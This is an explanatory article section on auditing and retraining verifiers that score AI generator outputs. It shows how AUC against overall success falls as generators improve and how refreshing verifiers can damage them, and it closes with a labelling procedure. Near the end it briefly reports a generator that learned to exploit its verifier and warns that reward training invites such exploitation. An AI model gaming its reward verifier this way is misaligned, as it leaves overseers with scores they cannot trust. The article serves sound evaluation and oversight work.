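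The operators of an app store want a score for a whole list of suggestions, but people judge the suggestions individually. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the formula to handle this mismatch in search results and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live experiment.

### When a better generator makes a good verifier look worse

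All of this assumes that the gold labels are for the property the verifier is meant to measure. A team may instead have labels for overall success and use them to check every verifier it runs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that such audits become less informative as the generator improves.

Suppose a list of suggestions succeeds only if it is both safe and relevant, and the team wants to check its safety verifier. Some failed lists are unsafe, and others are safe but irrelevant. Let q be the share of failures that are safe. The verifier's AUC against overall success is then

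AUC = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross

A_own is the chance that a successful list outscores an unsafe one, which is what a safety verifier should be good at. A_cross is the chance that a successful list outscores one that is safe but irrelevant. A perfect safety verifier gives both of those lists the same score, so its A_own is 1 and its A_cross is 0.5. Its AUC is therefore

1 − q/2

At first, perhaps 16% of failures are safe, and the perfect verifier's AUC is 0.92. After training, the generator rarely writes anything unsafe, so most of its remaining failures are safe but irrelevant lists. When 96% of failures are safe, the same verifier's AUC is 0.52, almost the same as guessing.

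Cieślak and Łubiński tested a format verifier before and after DPO on grade-school maths problems, where an answer had to be correct and in a required format. DPO raised the share of answers in the right format from 42% to 98%, and the share that were both correct and in the right format from 30% to 65%. The verifier's AUC for predicting overall success fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it still separated successful answers from badly formatted ones almost perfectly.

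Knowing the AUC and q doesn't always narrow down A_own. If the AUC is 0.92 and q is 0.16, A_own must be at least 0.90, but if the AUC is 0.52 and q is 0.96, A_own could be anything from 0 to 1.

#### How a worse verifier can win

The audit can also score a worse verifier above a better one. When q is large, AUC depends mostly on A_cross, so a safety verifier can raise its AUC by detecting cues about relevance. A model that predicts overall success gets the highest possible AUC, even if a perfect safety verifier is available.

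For two verifiers, the ranking flips when q exceeds

q* = (lead in A_own) / (lead in A_own + deficit in A_cross)

where the lead and the deficit are those of the better safety verifier. In an engine-design task, an exact check of whether a design was feasible had an A_own of 1 and an A_cross of 0.5. A learned verifier had 0.966 and 0.519. The lead is 0.034 and the deficit is 0.019, so q* is 0.64. The actual q was 0.97, and the learned verifier scored 0.532 while the exact check scored 0.515. The flip did not happen on the maths problems, because the learned format verifier's A_cross was below 0.5.

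Cieślak and Łubiński found a larger reversal in GoEmotions, a collection of online comments that people had labelled for emotion. They counted a comment as a success if it showed neither annoyance nor gratitude. A verifier for annoyance had an AUC of 0.679 against annoyance but only 0.442 against success. Adding a score for gratitude lowered the AUC against annoyance to 0.570 and raised the AUC against success to 0.681. They chose this pair of emotions after looking at the data, so the result shows that large reversals are possible but not how common they are.

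#### Why refreshing can damage a good verifier

A team that sees the AUC fall may retrain the verifier on the generator's latest outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on a task in which language models designed programs to process heart signals. The property was whether a program was valid and stayed within time and memory limits. They started with verifiers that measured this property perfectly, then retrained them in three ways. The table gives each verifier's AUC for the property itself on outputs from before the generator's training.

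| Retraining data | Llama, neural network | Llama, decision trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New outputs, labelled for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New outputs, labelled for the property | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus as many older outputs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

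(Llama and Phi are the generators, and the other label is the type of verifier.)

Labels for overall success did the most damage because they trained the verifier to treat valid programs as bad when those programs failed for another reason. Correct labels were usually enough to prevent this, but one of the four verifiers still fell to 0.765. The trained generators rarely broke the limits, so the new data contained few examples for the verifier to reject. Adding older outputs restored those examples and prevented the damage in all four cases.

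Retraining a verifier on overall success also made selection worse. When the retrained verifier screened 16 candidates, the chosen program broke the limits 1 to 6 percentage points more often and succeeded 2 to 6 points less often. Retraining did not reliably raise the AUC that had prompted it. The prediction that it would was the only one of six preregistered predictions to fail.

A rule to retrain whenever the AUC against success fell by 0.05 would have replaced all four perfect verifiers, while a similar rule based on the property itself, measured on a fixed set of outputs, would have replaced none.

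The GoEmotions data suggest that labeled examples of annoyed comments are more useful for repairing a verifier than randomly chosen ones. A verifier trained on correct labels that included only eight annoyed comments had an AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 random comments raised the AUC to 0.550, while adding 80 annoyed comments instead raised it to 0.606.

#### When the result does not apply

The audit is misleading only when it compares a verifier for one property with labels for overall success, using fresh outputs from a generator that rarely fails on that property. A team can avoid this by measuring the verifier against trusted labels for the property itself. Even then, retraining on fresh outputs can harm the verifier if too few of them fail on the property.

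A low AUC against success can occur whether the verifier is working or being exploited, so only labels for the property it judges can distinguish the two cases. The AUC was also low in another of the researchers' experiments, where a generator had learned to exploit its verifier. The verifier rated the generator's designs as almost certainly feasible, but only 1.8% were.

The formula is exact, but the evidence about retraining comes from only one task, with small verifiers and a property that a program can check. The researchers did not retrain a verifier based on a large language model or use a retrained verifier in reinforcement learning, and they do not claim that any company runs this exact loop. An app store could come close to it by judging its safety verifier on whether users accept the suggestions, since people reject safe suggestions for many reasons unrelated to safety.

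### A procedure for a few hundred labels

Here is one way to divide 400 labels for a single property, such as safety. The numbers are a starting point, not an established standard.

| Labels | Which outputs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Random outputs of the current generator | Held back, to estimate how often outputs have the property |
| 100 | Failures of the property, from any generator | Held back, to measure false acceptances |
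| 150 | Outputs near the cut-off, top-scoring outputs and more failures | Tuning or retraining the verifier |

The team should set aside the first 250 labels before tuning and should not use them to choose prompts, cut-offs or when to stop training. With 150 random labels, an estimate near 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which prediction-powered inference may narrow. If the verifier rejects all 100 failures, its false acceptance rate on that kind of failure is probably below 3%.

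A good generator rarely produces unsafe lists, so the team needs other sources of failures. It can save outputs from earlier generators, take lists that existing filters rejected, and write some examples by hand. It should keep these failures permanently and include some of them each time it retrains the verifier. Before replacing the old verifier, it should test both versions on the failures left out of training and on recent outputs.

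The labels should record whether each output has the property. If annotators also record whether each output succeeds overall, the team can calculate q, the share of overall failures that have the property, and see how many outputs in its fresh data fail because they lack it. When q is 0.96, only about four of 100 randomly chosen overall failures lack the property.

The team needs new labels when the generator, the written policy or the verifier's input changes, and when it starts drawing many more candidates. During reinforcement learning, it should also label a fresh sample at several checkpoints, although small samples will reveal only large changes. With 100 labels at each of two checkpoints, a team will usually detect a fall from 90% good outputs to 75%, but will usually miss a fall to 85%. Once the team has used a held-back set to make several decisions, it should treat that set as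 tuning data and collect a new one.

The final evaluation needs judges that did not supply the reward. Training can teach the generator to exploit the reward verifier's mistakes, so a high score from the same verifier is weak evidence of quality, as with Apple's offline figures. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* measured its final results with a model that it had not used for training. A separate model can still share the reward verifier's errors.

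People are the best final judges of the trained generator's outputs, preferably people who did not label the verifier's training data, since those labellers might repeat the same misunderstandings. If the team can collect only a few human labels, it can still use the reward verifier's scores through prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to estimate the verifier's average error and subtract it. These labels must be collected on outputs from the trained generator, because labels from before training would miss the verifier errors that the generator has learned to exploit.
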